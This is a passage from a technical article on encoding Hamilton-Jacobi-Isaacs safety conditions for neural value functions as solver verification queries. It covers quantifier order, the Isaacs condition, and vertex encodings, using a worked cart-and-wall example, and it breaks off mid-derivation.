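# Encoding Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs safety conditions on neural value functions as verification queries

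## The safety game and the condition a value function must meet

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a control engineering method for finding the states from which a controller can keep a system safe even when every outside influence works against it. The method treats safety as a game between the control and the disturbance, and summarizes the outcome in a value function, whose sign at each state separates safe states from unsafe ones. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a widely used tutorial, lists the method's strengths as general nonlinear dynamics and a formal treatment of bounded disturbances. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so researchers now represent value functions with neural networks. But a trained network only approximates the true function, and a wrong sign at a single state can mean a crash. Automated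 solvers can prove that a network has no such flaw if the safety condition is first written in a form they accept.

### Two players and a set to avoid

The state x is a list of n numbers, say positions, speeds and angles, and it changes over time according to

ẋ = f(x, u, d).

Here u is the control input and d is the disturbance input, each from a bounded set of allowed values. The disturbance can represent wind, model error or another pilot, and in each case the analysis uses the worst allowed disturbance. Many systems have control-affine dynamics, f(x) + G(x)u + E(x)d, in which the velocity at each fixed state is a constant plus a linear function of the two inputs. *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary* (Sutavani and Vaidya, 2026) uses this form.

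A constraint function g is zero or negative on the states to avoid and positive everywhere else. The signed distance to the set of those states is always a valid choice.

*A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) considers two aircraft and defines the avoided set as all states in which they are within five miles of each other. A controller who waits until they are 5.1 miles apart and closing head-on has waited too long, so the controller has to act before the aircraft enter a larger set. This set, the backward reachable tube, contains all states from which the disturbance can force entry into the avoided set within a given time, whatever the control does. The tube reaches many miles ahead of an aircraft and hardly at all behind, because the aircraft always flies forward. Mitchell and colleagues ran about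 1,600 cases with traffic data from the Oakland control centre, and their precomputed tubes flagged every potential conflict, with three false alarms.

(The literature also has the backward reachable *set*, which covers only entry at exactly the end of the period. For safety the tube is the right object, since a collision halfway through counts too.)

Whether a state lies in the tube is a yes-or-no matter, and the standard way to compute it is to keep score. Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026), in *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, score an avoidance task by the lowest value that g takes along the trajectory. A positive score means that the system stayed clear throughout. The control plays for a high score and the disturbance for a low one. The value function V(t, x) is the score under best play on both sides, starting from state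 x at time t and running to a fixed final time T:

V(t, x) = inf over δ, sup over u, of the minimum of g(x(s)) for t ≤ s ≤ T,

where δ is a strategy by which the disturbance responds to the control's moves so far, without knowledge of later ones. If V(t, x) is positive, the control can keep the state out of the avoided set until T. If it is negative, the disturbance can force the state in.

The convention "V ≥ 0 means safe" counts states with V = 0 as safe, which is slightly too permissive. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) proves that the safe states are exactly those with V > 0, as long as the avoided set is closed and the velocities available to the disturbance at each state form a convex set. Under these conditions, the disturbance can force a state with V = 0 to touch the avoided set. Without convexity,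 states with V = 0 can be safe or unsafe. The paper gives a counterexample in which the disturbance can only be +1 or −1, and the control can avoid the forbidden point from some of these states but not from others. The distinction matters little in practice, because subtracting a small positive constant from g lowers V by the same constant, so V ≥ 0 for the new function implies V > 0 for the old one.

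### From the game to an equation

Suppose for a moment that only the end counts, so that the score is g(x(T)). Under best play the value does not change along the way, because the score to expect now is the score to expect a moment later. Over a short time h, V changes by about h times

∂V/∂t + ∇V·f(x, u, d).

The first term is the change due to the clock. The gradient ∇V is the list of partial derivatives of V with respect to the n state variables, and its dot product with the velocity f is the change due to motion. At each instant the control picks u to make that product large, and the disturbance picks d to make it small. The result is the Hamiltonian,

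H(x, ∇V) = max over u, min over d, of ∇V·f(x, u, d),

which is the best rate of change that the control can guarantee. Setting the total change to zero gives ∂V/∂t + H = 0, with V(T, x) = g(x) at the end. This is already a large saving: a contest over entire input histories has become, at each state, a contest over two short lists of numbers.

For safety, however, the equation is wrong. The control could steer the system into the avoided set and out the other side before T, and the final score would show nothing amiss. Mitchell and colleagues closed this loophole by handing the disturbance one more input, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the whole velocity. Setting it to 0 freezes the system. As soon as the state enters the avoided set, the disturbance can freeze it there until T, and the bad score stands. What does the extra input do to the Hamiltonian? The smallest value of λH for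 λ between 0 and 1 is H itself when H is negative, and 0 otherwise. So the equation for a tube, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs (HJI) equation, is

∂V/∂t + min{0, H(x, ∇V)} = 0, with V(T, x) = g(x).

Where H is positive or zero, the control can keep the value from falling, and V does not depend on t. Where H is negative, V is lower the more time remains, because the disturbance has longer to reduce it. V therefore never exceeds g. Grid programs get the same effect by keeping the smaller of the old and new values after each step backward in time. Many papers write the equation as a variational inequality, min{∂V/∂t + H, g − V} = 0, whose solution is the same value function.

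Even when the dynamics and g are smooth, the true V can have kinks where ∇V does not exist, so mathematicians use a generalised notion of solution called the viscosity solution.

Solving the equation exactly is more than safety requires. Take a smooth candidate V and suppose that two inequalities hold at every state and time:

V(t, x) ≤ g(x), and ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V) ≥ 0.

The second inequality means that some allowed control keeps V from falling, whatever the disturbance does. If the system starts from a state with V ≥ 0 and keeps applying such a control, V stays at least 0 until T. Since g is at least as large as V, g also stays at least 0, so the system stays safe. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard name for such a function, a subsolution. A subsolution lies at or below the true value function everywhere, so it may classify some safe states as unsafe but never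 the reverse. If V does not depend on time, the first term of the second inequality vanishes and the guarantee has no time limit, though invariant sets have their own conditions.

### A cart and a wall

The smallest example with all the ingredients is a cart on a straight track, with position x1 and speed x2:

x1' = x2, x2' = u + d, |u| ≤ 1, |d| ≤ 0.25.

There is a wall at position 1, so g(x) = 1 − x1. Control theorists call this system the double integrator and use it often. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) uses a version in which the disturbance acts on the position instead of the speed.

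The hardest braking is u = −1 and the worst disturbance is d = 0.25, so the cart is guaranteed a deceleration of 0.75. From speed x2 it needs a distance of x2²/(2 × 0.75), or (2/3)x2², to stop. With no time limit, a cart moving towards the wall is safe if x1 + (2/3)x2² ≤ 1, and a cart that stands still or moves away is safe anywhere up to the wall. On a plot with position on the horizontal axis and speed on the vertical axis, the safe set lies to the left of a boundary that follows the wall at negative speeds and curves left as a parabola at positive speeds. Without the disturbance, the coefficient would be 1/2 instead of 2/3, and the parabola would be the full-braking curve x1 = 1 − x2²/2, one of the family that *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) gives for the same control limit.

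This is one of the few systems whose value function fits on a line or two. Write τ = T − t for the time left. For x2 > 0,

V = 1 − x1 − x2τ + 0.375τ² while τ is less than x2/0.75, which is too short a time to stop in;

V = 1 − x1 − (2/3)x2² for longer times.

For x2 ≤ 0, V is 1 − x1. The Hamiltonian is H = (∂V/∂x1)x2 + 0.75|∂V/∂x2|, since the control can add up to |∂V/∂x2| and the disturbance can subtract up to a quarter of that. In the first formula, ∂V/∂t is x2 − 0.75τ and H is −x2 + 0.75τ, so they sum to zero, as the equation requires. In the second, both are zero.

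Suppose the cart is at x1 = 0.5, moving toward the wall at speed 1. It is half a unit from the wall, so g = 0.5. With 0.4 time units left, V is 0.16. V falls to zero at τ = 2/3 and settles at −1/6 for long horizons. The state is therefore unsafe from the start, even though V is positive for horizons shorter than 2/3.

### Grids, networks and small errors

Very few practical systems can be solved by hand. The classical method stores V on a grid and works backward from T. With 101 points along each axis, a three-dimensional grid holds about a million values and takes 4 megabytes in single precision, while a six-dimensional grid holds about a trillion and takes over 4 terabytes. In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues could handle one to three dimensions interactively, and called four or five slow but feasible. Hardware has since made the computation much faster. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online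 Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, compute a standard three-dimensional pursuit tube in 9 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, and a four-dimensional one in 16 milliseconds with only 31 points per axis. But the size of the grid still grows exponentially with dimension. A grid solution is also not quite a proof, because Mitchell and colleagues note that their scheme aims for accuracy and that its error can have either sign.

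A neural network V_θ(t, x), with adjustable weights θ, can replace the table. This approach follows DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (Li, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes its current form. Training draws random pairs of state and time. At each pair, the program computes V_θ and its derivatives, evaluates H, and forms the residual, the amount by which V_θ fails to satisfy the equation there. The loss is the average squared residual, and gradient descent adjusts θ to lower it. Training does not require the true solution. The final condition can be a second term in the loss, or the network's design can guarantee it. If V_θ is defined as g(x) + (T − t)N_θ(t, x), where N_θ is the raw network output, it equals g at time T for any weights. Li and colleagues report examples with 2 to 50 state variables. In the two-dimensional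 example, the loss fell to about 10⁻⁶ and the volume of the tube differed from that of a grid solution by 0.11%.

That accuracy is impressive, but it is not a proof, because the loss is an average over sampled points. Suppose the equation fails badly in a cube one tenth as wide as the domain in each direction. In two dimensions the cube fills 1% of the domain, and random sampling finds it quickly. In ten dimensions it fills one part in ten billion, and a million random samples miss it with a probability of 99.99%. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in practice. Verification fails if even one counterexample exists, and in high dimensions the sparse ones that remain are very hard to find.

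The usual loss also ignores the sign of the error. Where ∂V/∂t + H is negative, the error pushes the learned value above the true one, so unsafe states can be classified as safe. A positive error only enlarges the region classified as unsafe. Givens and colleagues therefore penalise negative values and aim for a small positive margin. They also prove a correction for networks that satisfy V_θ ≤ g and the final condition. If ∂V_θ/∂t + H is nowhere below −δ, then every state with V_θ > δT is safe over a horizon of length T. This bound must hold everywhere, but as they acknowledge, finitely many samples give only a probabilistic estimate of δ.

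### What a verification query asks

A verification query searches an entire region instead of sampling points from it. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) defines a query by a network, a domain of inputs and a set of outputs. The solutions are the inputs in the domain that the network maps into the output set. For a safety check, the output set contains the outputs that amount to failure. The paper considers a system that moves in discrete steps under a fixed control policy. With the signs converted, its violation set contains every state with V(x) ≥ 0 at which either g(x) is negative or V is negative at the next step. The certificate is valid exactly when that set is empty.

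The cart illustrates this in continuous time. Suppose we ignore the disturbance and propose V = 1 − x1 − x2²/2 for positive speeds. The query searches for a counterexample, a state with x2 > 0, V ≥ 0 and H < 0. Here H = −x2 + 0.75x2 = −0.25x2, so every state with x2 > 0 and V ≥ 0 is a counterexample, including the doomed state from before, x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 1. The more conservative V = 1 − x1 − x2² gives H = 0.5x2, so it has no counterexample and is sound, although it excludes some safe states. The arithmetic is this easy only because the maximum and minimum in H reduce to an absolute value. In general, H < 0 means that every control fails against some disturbance, and a search for a single point cannot directly express a condition on every control.

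If the solver establishes that no such point exists, it has proved that the condition holds throughout the searched domain, but only for the model of the dynamics in the query. If the solver returns a point, the condition fails there, though the state may still be safe. For example, x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 is also a counterexample to the careless proposal, yet a cart there can stop a third of a unit short of the wall. Sometimes the solver runs out of time or precision before reaching either result, which leaves the question open. Clement and colleagues continue training in that case.

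Most of this verification uses three families of solver. An SMT solver decides whether a logical combination of equations and inequalities has a solution. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) handles linear constraints in which some variables must be integers, and those integer variables can encode which linear piece of a piecewise-linear network is active. Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on a network's output for all inputs in a box. *GUARDIAN* (2026) lists CROWN and auto_LiRPA among the tools for bound propagation.

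Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) describe a complete run in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*. They used a network with a single hidden layer of 16 neurons to approximate the forward reachable set of a double integrator without a disturbance. This set contains the states the system can reach from a given starting region. They then used the SMT solver dReal to search for any point where the residual or the error in the boundary condition exceeded a threshold. If no such point exists, the learned function is within a known distance ε of the true one everywhere. dReal works with a small numerical tolerance, so a point it returns may be spurious, but its answer "no solution" is exact.

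For ε = 0.30 the proof took 1,367 seconds. At 0.27 the solver found a counterexample in 22 seconds. After the network was trained further near that point, the solver certified 0.27 in 2,735 seconds and then 0.243 in 5,537. At 0.2187 it found another counterexample, and further training could not repair the network. The final bound of 0.243 is loose, given that the function defining the starting region, x1² + x2² − 0.5, never goes below −0.5. These timings are typical in that a counterexample, if one exists, tends to turn up quickly, while a proof has to rule out counterexamples across the entire domain. The longest proof here took an hour and a half for two state variables and sixteen neurons. Yang and colleagues, who used MILP, report more than two hours for a fairly small network with four state variables.

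## Turning "some control, every disturbance" into a search for a counterexample

The query for the cart contained only the state, but queries for other systems need more care. The safety condition contains the quantifiers "for every" and "there is", and swapping them changes what a solver's answer proves.

Written out in full, the condition is:

for every x with V(x) ≥ 0, there is a u in U such that, for every d in D, ∇V(x)·f(x, u, d) ≥ −αV(x).

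Here U and D are the sets of allowed controls and disturbances, and α is a nonnegative constant chosen by the designer. With α = 0, the control must be able to keep V from falling at all, as in the cart example. A positive α lets V fall, but the maximum rate shrinks as V approaches zero. Along a trajectory V then stays at or above V(0)e^(−αt), so it never goes from positive to negative. If V also depends on time, the same logic applies with ∂V/∂t added to the left-hand side and t included as a variable alongside x.

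### Negating the condition

Write m(x, u, d) for the margin ∇V(x)·f(x, u, d) + αV(x), so that the inequality becomes m ≥ 0. The negation then works from the outside in:

1. The condition fails if there is an x with V(x) ≥ 0 at which no control works.
2. No control works if every u in U fails.
3. A control u fails if there is a d in D with m(x, u, d) < 0.

A counterexample is an x with V(x) ≥ 0 such that, for every u in U, there is a d in D with m(x, u, d) < 0. Negating the original condition swaps "for every" and "there is" but keeps x, u and d in the same order.

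A solver searches for values that satisfy a formula, so a variable in a query always means "there is". The state x fits this directly. The disturbance d comes after "for every u", so its value can depend on the control. For example, the gust that defeats hard braking may differ from the one that defeats gentle braking. The control is therefore the difficult variable to encode, which may seem odd because the disturbance is the adversary. Once "for every u" is removed, d becomes an ordinary solver variable like x.

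If an actuator has only two settings, u₁ and u₂, "for every u" means "for u₁ and for u₂". The query then looks for x, d₁ and d₂ with m(x, u₁, d₁) < 0 and m(x, u₂, d₂) < 0, with a separate copy of the disturbance for each control. A continuous range of controls would require infinitely many copies, so the query needs a different encoding. For control-affine dynamics, the corner points of the control set are enough.

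If the maximum and minimum have a formula, both inputs drop out and the query becomes V(x) ≥ 0 and H(x, ∇V) + αV(x) < 0, with x as the only unknown. Solanki and colleagues built their queries similarly. Their solver's only variables are t and x, and they obtain H, which already includes the maximum over u and the minimum over d, by differentiating the network symbolically. They also split the search into parts that run in parallel, with separate "too high" and "too low" versions for each error. The proof is complete only when the solver finds no counterexample in any part. Their double integrator had no disturbance, so the run did not test the minimum.

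The negation is the strict inequality m < 0, but some solvers accept only "less than or equal to". Searching for m ≤ 0 is still sound, because an empty result proves the stronger statement m > 0. But it rejects every V that meets the condition with equality, including the exact value function of the cart. For an unlimited horizon, that function's best guaranteed rate is exactly zero wherever the cart moves toward the wall.

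The other requirement from the safety game, V ≤ g, involves neither the control nor the disturbance, so checking it only requires searching for a state x with V(x) > g(x).

### What a failed search proves

A query with a missing or misplaced quantifier still returns an answer. The table lists four quantifier orders, with the cart as a test case. The candidate value functions are V = 1 − x1 − c·x2² for positive speeds and V = 1 − x1 otherwise, with α = 0. A larger c means a longer assumed stopping distance, and the true requirement is c ≥ 2/3. At positive speeds, V changes at the rate −x2(1 + 2c(u + d)).

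| Counterexample the solver looks for | What a failed search proves | As a safety proof | Values of c that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| some x; for every u, some d | one control works against every disturbance | exact | 2/3 or more |
| some x, some u, some d | every control works against every disturbance | sound, needlessly strong | none |
| some x; for every u, every d | some control works against at least one disturbance | unsound | 0.4 or more |
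| some x, some d; for every u | each disturbance has a control that works against it | unsound in general | 2/3 or more |

It is easy to make the query needlessly strong by declaring u as a variable with its limits, just like x and d. The solver then looks for a control, as well as a state, that violates the condition. On the cart, it picks full acceleration toward the wall and rejects every candidate, including the exact value function. If a system does pass, the proof is valid, but the system must be one that stays safe under any control. The designer can notice the mistake because the counterexamples persist no matter how long the network is trained.

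The version with "every d" in the violation is worse because the solver reports a proof even though the certificate is wrong. This version accepts c = 0.4, which corresponds to a deceleration of 1.25, or full braking plus the strongest helpful disturbance. A cart at x1 = 0.55 moving toward the wall at speed 1 has V = 0.05, so the certificate classifies it as safe. But the wall is 0.45 away, and the cart needs a distance of 0.5 to stop under full braking with no disturbance, so it hits the wall.

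These statements run from strong to weak, and each implies the next. If every control works against every disturbance, then any one of them does. If one control works against every disturbance, then each disturbance has a control that works against it. If each disturbance has such a control, then at least one pair works. A safety proof needs one control that works against every disturbance. Proving a stronger statement is also enough, but that statement can be false even when such a control exists. A weaker statement can be true when no such control exists, so proving it does not establish safety.

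On the cart, though, putting d before u gives the right answer, 2/3. This may be a coincidence, depending on whether the control or the disturbance moves first.

### Who moves first

"One control against every disturbance" means that u depends only on the state x. A digital controller works this way because it reads the state and sends a command before the gust arrives. If each disturbance instead had its own control, u would also depend on d, and the controller would have to measure the gust and respond at the same instant, which few controllers can do. A safety proof therefore needs the maximum over u of the minimum over d, where u is chosen before d. The reverse order, the minimum over d of the maximum over u, chooses u using knowledge of d that the controller will not have.

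In a game that runs continuously, "first" is harder to define. Bernhard (2013), in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*, traces the subject to Rufus Isaacs's work on pursuit in the 1950s and notes that strategies that react to the opponent are difficult to define. Fleming and Hernández–Hernández (2017), in *Mixed Strategies for Deterministic Differential Games*, credit Elliott and Kalton with defining a lower and an upper value, depending on which player has the better information.

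The δ in the formula for V is a non-anticipative strategy, which maps an entire control signal to an entire disturbance signal. If two control signals agree up to some time s, the resulting disturbance signals also agree up to s. The disturbance at time s can therefore depend on the control input at s as well as on earlier inputs.

This notation hides a trap. Hirsch and colleagues state that if V > 0, then for every strategy δ there is a control signal that keeps the system safe, and if V < 0, one strategy defeats every control signal. "For every δ there is a u" looks like the optimistic order. But δ is a rule for replying and not a disturbance. In a game with a single move, δ assigns a d to each u, and the best δ assigns to each u the d that hurts it most. Hence

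min over δ, max over u, of m(u, δ(u)) = max over u, min over d, of m(u, d).

*Differential Hybrid Games* (Platzer, 2015) proves a version of this swap for continuous functions on closed and bounded sets. For games over time, Evans and Souganidis (1984) proved the corresponding theorem, which states that the value under these strategies solves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation with the max-min Hamiltonian. Mitchell and colleagues use a special case of that theorem to prove their equation for the tube.

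Wind does not respond to the position of the rudder, but the game lets the disturbance depend on the control's present input. Mitchell and colleagues compare four arrangements. In open-loop play, both sides fix their whole input signals in advance, so it does not model a controller that reacts. Anticipative strategies let the disturbance use the control's future inputs, which is too harsh. State feedback, in which each side sees only the current state, would describe real controllers best, but it is harder to turn into an equation. Non-anticipative strategies give the disturbance everything that state feedback would, plus the control's present input. The game's value under them is never higher than under state feedback, so the computed tube includes every state that belongs in it.

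As a result, the analysis is somewhat pessimistic. If d stands for an uncertain mass, for example, the analysis allows that mass to jump from one instant to the next. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this can be excessive for parameters that are constant or change slowly.

### The Isaacs condition

The player who moves last never does worse for it. To see why, fix any u₀ and d₀. The minimum of m(u₀, d) over d is at most m(u₀, d₀), which in turn is at most the maximum of m(u, d₀) over u. Since this holds for every choice of u₀ and d₀,

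max over u, min over d, of m ≤ min over d, max over u, of m.

The Isaacs condition is that the two sides are equal for every state and every possible gradient. As Fleming and Hernández–Hernández recall, when the condition holds, the lower and upper values of the game coincide, and knowing the opponent's current move gives a player no advantage.

Control-affine dynamics always satisfy the Isaacs condition because their margin is a sum in which no term contains both u and d, so the best u and the worst d can be chosen independently. The cart satisfies it for the same reason, since its u and d simply add. Sutavani and Vaidya list the condition as an assumption, but it holds automatically for the control-affine dynamics they study. The Intent Lab at Carnegie Mellon University says that non-anticipative strategies become necessary when the dynamics do not separate in this way.

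The rate (u − d)², with the control u and the disturbance d both between −1 and 1, breaks the condition that max-min equals min-max. If u is chosen first, setting d = u makes the rate 0 for any u, so max-min is 0. If d is chosen first, the best u is an endpoint farthest from d, which gives a rate of (1 + |d|)². This is smallest at d = 0, so min-max is 1.

Suppose a one-dimensional system moves according to x' = (u − d)² − 0.5, with x ≤ 0 as the set to avoid, and the proposed value function is V = x with α = 0. With the quantifiers in the correct order, the guaranteed rate is −0.5, and every state with V ≥ 0 is a counterexample. From x = 1, a disturbance that copies the control brings the system to the avoided set in 2 time units. In the reverse order, the rate is +0.5, and the solver wrongly certifies that the system is safe forever. If the controller computes u from x by a fixed rule, an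 adversary who knows the rule can compute u from x too, without a sensor on the actuator.

Using the same disturbance variable for every control setting can make the solver report a proof when the safety condition fails. Suppose the actuator in this system has only the settings −1 and 1. With a separate copy of the disturbance for each setting, the solver looks for d₁ with (−1 − d₁)² < 0.5 and d₂ with (1 − d₂)² < 0.5. It finds d₁ = −1 and d₂ = 1, a correct counterexample. If the programmer writes d in both places, d must be both below −0.29 and above 0.29. No such number exists, so the solver reports a proof. Sharing d amounts to choosing the disturbance before the control. This is harmless with control-affine dynamics, so a programmer can easily carry the shortcut over to a system where it causes errors.

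The condition can fail when the rate contains a product of the two inputs. Fleming and Hernández–Hernández give the example of the rate u·d, with each input equal to −1 or 1. If each input can take any value from −1 to 1, the two orders agree.

The control can recover the whole difference between the two orders, on average, by choosing its input at random. If a fair coin decides between u = −1 and u = 1, the average of (u − d)² is 1 + d², which is at least 1 for every d. Fleming and Hernández–Hernández develop this idea by cutting time into short steps and letting both players draw their inputs independently at each step. As the steps shrink, the value of the game tends to a limit between the lower and the upper value. But the benefit requires that the disturbance not depend on the control's current draw, and a worst-case safety proof cannot assume that.

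Some methods order the players one way in the definition of the game and the other way in the equation, and rely on an assumption to make the two agree. Yang, Gim and Kim (2026), in *Solving nonconvex Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equations with PINN-based policy iteration*, train neural networks on games with random noise and running costs. Their value function lets the maximising player reply to the minimising one, while their Hamiltonian has the maximising player commit first. The two agree because the paper assumes that the running cost plus the rate term is strongly convex in the minimiser's input and strongly concave in the maximiser's. An avoidance game has no running cost, so this sum is zero wherever the gradient is zero, and the assumption fails. For these games, the Isaacs condition has to come from the dynamics instead.

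### The same quantifiers in a proof rule

Platzer builds the correct order into a formal logic for games. To prove that a player can keep a property true, his rule for differential game invariants requires that, at every state, the player has one input that gives the derivative the right sign for every input of the opponent. This is the condition above with α = 0, except that Platzer checks it at all states, not only where V ≥ 0. In one of his examples, the control y and the disturbance z both lie between −1 and 1, and x' = −1 + 2y + z. With y = 1 the velocity is 1 + z, which is never negative, so the control can keep x at 1 or above.

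Platzer's larger example is an airship with a propeller of strength p, in a steady wind, with turbulence of strength r from any direction. The controller must set the propeller's direction before it knows the turbulence. With Platzer's values of p = 0.75 and r = 0.5, and with a wind of speed 1 and an obstacle of radius 1, the propeller can guarantee a sideways speed of only 0.25 against the worst turbulence. The airship can therefore take 4 time units to move sideways by one radius, and in that time the wind carries it 4 units. Platzer therefore draws the two tangents to the obstacle from the point 4 units upwind of its centre, and proves that an airship on the outer side of either tangent can stay there. The wind pushes the airship toward the tangent at a speed of 0.25, which the propeller can cancel even in the worst turbulence.

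The unsound query with "every d" in the violation would treat the turbulence as helping the propeller. Together they reach 1.25, more than the wind, so the query would accept the edge of the obstacle as the boundary of the safe set. An airship just upwind of the obstacle would count as safe even though its propeller cannot hold it there.

The rule is not obviously sound, because it only supplies a good input at each state. A soundness proof must also show that these choices combine into one control signal that works against every non-anticipative strategy. Platzer proves this by showing that the invariant gives a subsolution of the max-min equation. He also repairs an earlier published proof that had a circular dependency between quantifiers, an error its authors confirmed.

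The premises in this logic are statements about real numbers, built from polynomials, minima and maxima. An algorithm can decide any such statement with its quantifiers in place, so nobody needs to remove "for every u" by hand. In principle this covers networks built from sums and the function max(0, z), though not those that use sines or hyperbolic tangents. But the worst-case running time of these algorithms grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables, and even a small network adds dozens. Verifying neural value functions therefore depends on eliminating the control before the solver starts.

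## Replacing the control set by its corner points

If the dynamics are control-affine and the control set is a polytope, a check at each corner of the set can replace "for every u" in the violation condition. At any fixed state, the rate of change of V is an affine function of u, so its maximum over the set occurs at a corner.

### Why a corner is enough

Fix a state x. For the dynamics f(x) + G(x)u + E(x)d, the rate of change of V is

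∇V·f + a·u + b·d.

The vector a has one entry per control input, aᵢ = ∇V·Gᵢ, where Gᵢ is the i-th column of G. One extra unit of input i adds aᵢ to the rate. Likewise, one extra unit of disturbance input j adds bⱼ = ∇V·Eⱼ. If V is a large network, a and b may change erratically from one state to the next, but they are constant at a fixed x.

Let the control set U be a polytope, which is a bounded set with flat faces and finitely many corners, or vertices, v₁, …, v_k. Every point of U is a weighted average of the vertices, u = λ₁v₁ + … + λ_k v_k, with weights that are nonnegative and add up to 1. Therefore

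a·u = λ₁(a·v₁) + … + λ_k(a·v_k) ≤ the largest of a·v₁, …, a·v_k,

because an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. The vertices are themselves allowed controls, so some control attains this bound. The maximum over infinitely many controls is thus the largest of k numbers. The same argument with "smallest" covers the disturbance, whose vertices are w₁, …, w_l. Since no term contains both inputs, the two choices do not interfere, and

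H = ∇V·f + max over i of a·vᵢ + min over j of b·wⱼ.

The best vertex differs from state to state, so the formula does not imply that one extreme setting works everywhere. The vertices are needed only for the proof. In operation, the controller can use any input that satisfies the inequality at the current state, so it does not have to jump between extremes. The interior of U has no effect on H, so a thruster that can only be at −1 or +1 has the same H as one that can also take every value in between.

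### Boxes and balls

Most actuators have separate limits, which makes U a box. If input i lies between −rᵢ and rᵢ, the product aᵢuᵢ is largest when uᵢ sits at the limit with the same sign as aᵢ, and its value there is rᵢ|aᵢ|. Each input contributes its own term. With disturbance limits sⱼ,

H = ∇V·f + Σ rᵢ|∇V·Gᵢ| − Σ sⱼ|∇V·Eⱼ|.

For example, take two controls with limits of 1 and a = (2, −3). The four vertices give −1, 5, −5 and 1. The largest is 5, which equals |2| + |−3|.

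Limits are often asymmetric. If uᵢ ranges over an interval with midpoint cᵢ and half-width rᵢ, its contribution is cᵢaᵢ + rᵢ|aᵢ|. For a disturbance, the second term has a minus sign. Suppose the cart's brakes can deliver 1 but its engine only 0.5, so u lies between −1 and 0.5, with midpoint −0.25 and half-width 0.75. When the cart approaches the wall and a is negative, the contribution is 0.25|a| + 0.75|a| = |a|, the same as before, because only the brakes matter in this case.

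Some limits apply to the inputs jointly. If a vehicle can push in any direction with total strength up to r, U is a ball. A ball has no finite list of corners, but there is a formula for the maximum of a·u over it. The product is largest when u points along a, so the maximum is r‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the Euclidean length. For a disturbance in a ball of radius s, the term is −s‖b‖. In Platzer's airship example, both sets are balls, with a propeller of strength 0.75 against turbulence of strength 0.5. Both act directly on the position, so H is ∇V·(wind) + 0.25‖∇V‖.

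Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, use the norm term in a stability problem. A Lyapunov function is an energy-like function that should fall along every trajectory, here until the state is close to the origin. The disturbance may be any signal whose length is at most ε(x), a known bound that can vary with the state. They add ‖∇V·E‖ε(x) to the rate and require the sum to be negative because their V has to fall; if V had to stay up, the term would be subtracted. In their pendulum example, the disturbance is 0.1 sin(2πt) − 0.1x2, a fluctuating torque plus friction. Its magnitude never exceeds 0.1 + 0.1|x2|, which can serve as ε(x). The test is stricter than this particular signal requires, but it is exact for the full set of signals within the bound, because that set always includes one that points in the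 worst direction.

A solver that cannot handle square roots needs a polytope in place of each ball. The control's polytope must lie inside its ball, and the disturbance's must enclose its ball, so that the proof understates the control's influence and overstates the disturbance's. In two dimensions, a regular octagon inscribed in the control's ball gives at least 92% of r‖a‖, and one circumscribed around the disturbance's ball gives at most 108% of s‖b‖. In higher dimensions, equally good polytopes need many more corners.

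### What the solver receives

The condition fails at x when H + αV < 0. A maximum is negative when every candidate is negative, while a minimum is negative as soon as one candidate is. The query is therefore to find a state x with V(x) ≥ 0, and a disturbance vertex wⱼ, such that

∇V·f + a·vᵢ + b·wⱼ + αV < 0 for every i from 1 to k.

The control vertices give k inequalities that must all hold at the same x. The disturbance vertices are alternatives, so the programmer can join them with "or" in one query or run a separate query for each. A third option is to declare d as a variable that ranges over the whole disturbance set. For uncertain parameters, Wei and colleagues similarly suggest checking the inequality at each vertex if the dynamics are linear in the parameters, and otherwise searching over states and parameters together.

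All k inequalities use the same disturbance. This simplification produced a false proof for the rate (u − d)², but it causes no error for control-affine dynamics.

A box with m inputs has 2^m vertices, so six controls need 64 inequalities, while the formula for the same box has only six absolute values. The following table compares the encodings for a system with n state variables, six controls and three disturbances, where the controls and disturbances all have box limits.

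| Encoding | Unknowns | Inequalities on the rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| vertices for both players | n | 64 | 8 |
| control vertices, d as a variable | n + 3 | 64 | 1 |
| absolute values for both players | n | 1, with 9 absolute values | 1 |

The last row can involve as many cases as the first, because each of its nine absolute values requires a choice of sign. This allows 512 combinations, equal to the 64 × 8 of the first row. In practice, a solver that splits the domain into small pieces often finds that a sign is fixed throughout a piece, so it doesn't have to consider both signs there.

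For the controls, the encoding can avoid the choice by replacing each |aᵢ| with a new variable tᵢ and requiring tᵢ ≥ aᵢ and tᵢ ≥ −aᵢ. The solver searches for a negative rate, and making tᵢ larger than |aᵢ| only raises the rate. Six controls therefore require six extra variables and twelve simple inequalities. This method fails for the disturbance, whose absolute values enter with a minus sign. The solver could lower the rate by making those variables arbitrarily large, and so return spurious counterexamples.

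If the control limit is |u₁| + … + |u_m| ≤ r, the control set has only 2m corners, and the control's contribution is r times the largest |aᵢ|. Some polytopes, however, are given as a list of faces and have too many corners to write down, so they require linear duality.

### The cart, worked through

For the cart, x1' = x2 and x2' = u + d, with |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 0.25. Write p1 and p2 for ∂V/∂x1 and ∂V/∂x2. The drift f is (x2, 0), and both inputs act on the speed alone, so a = b = p2, and the box formula gives the same Hamiltonian as before:

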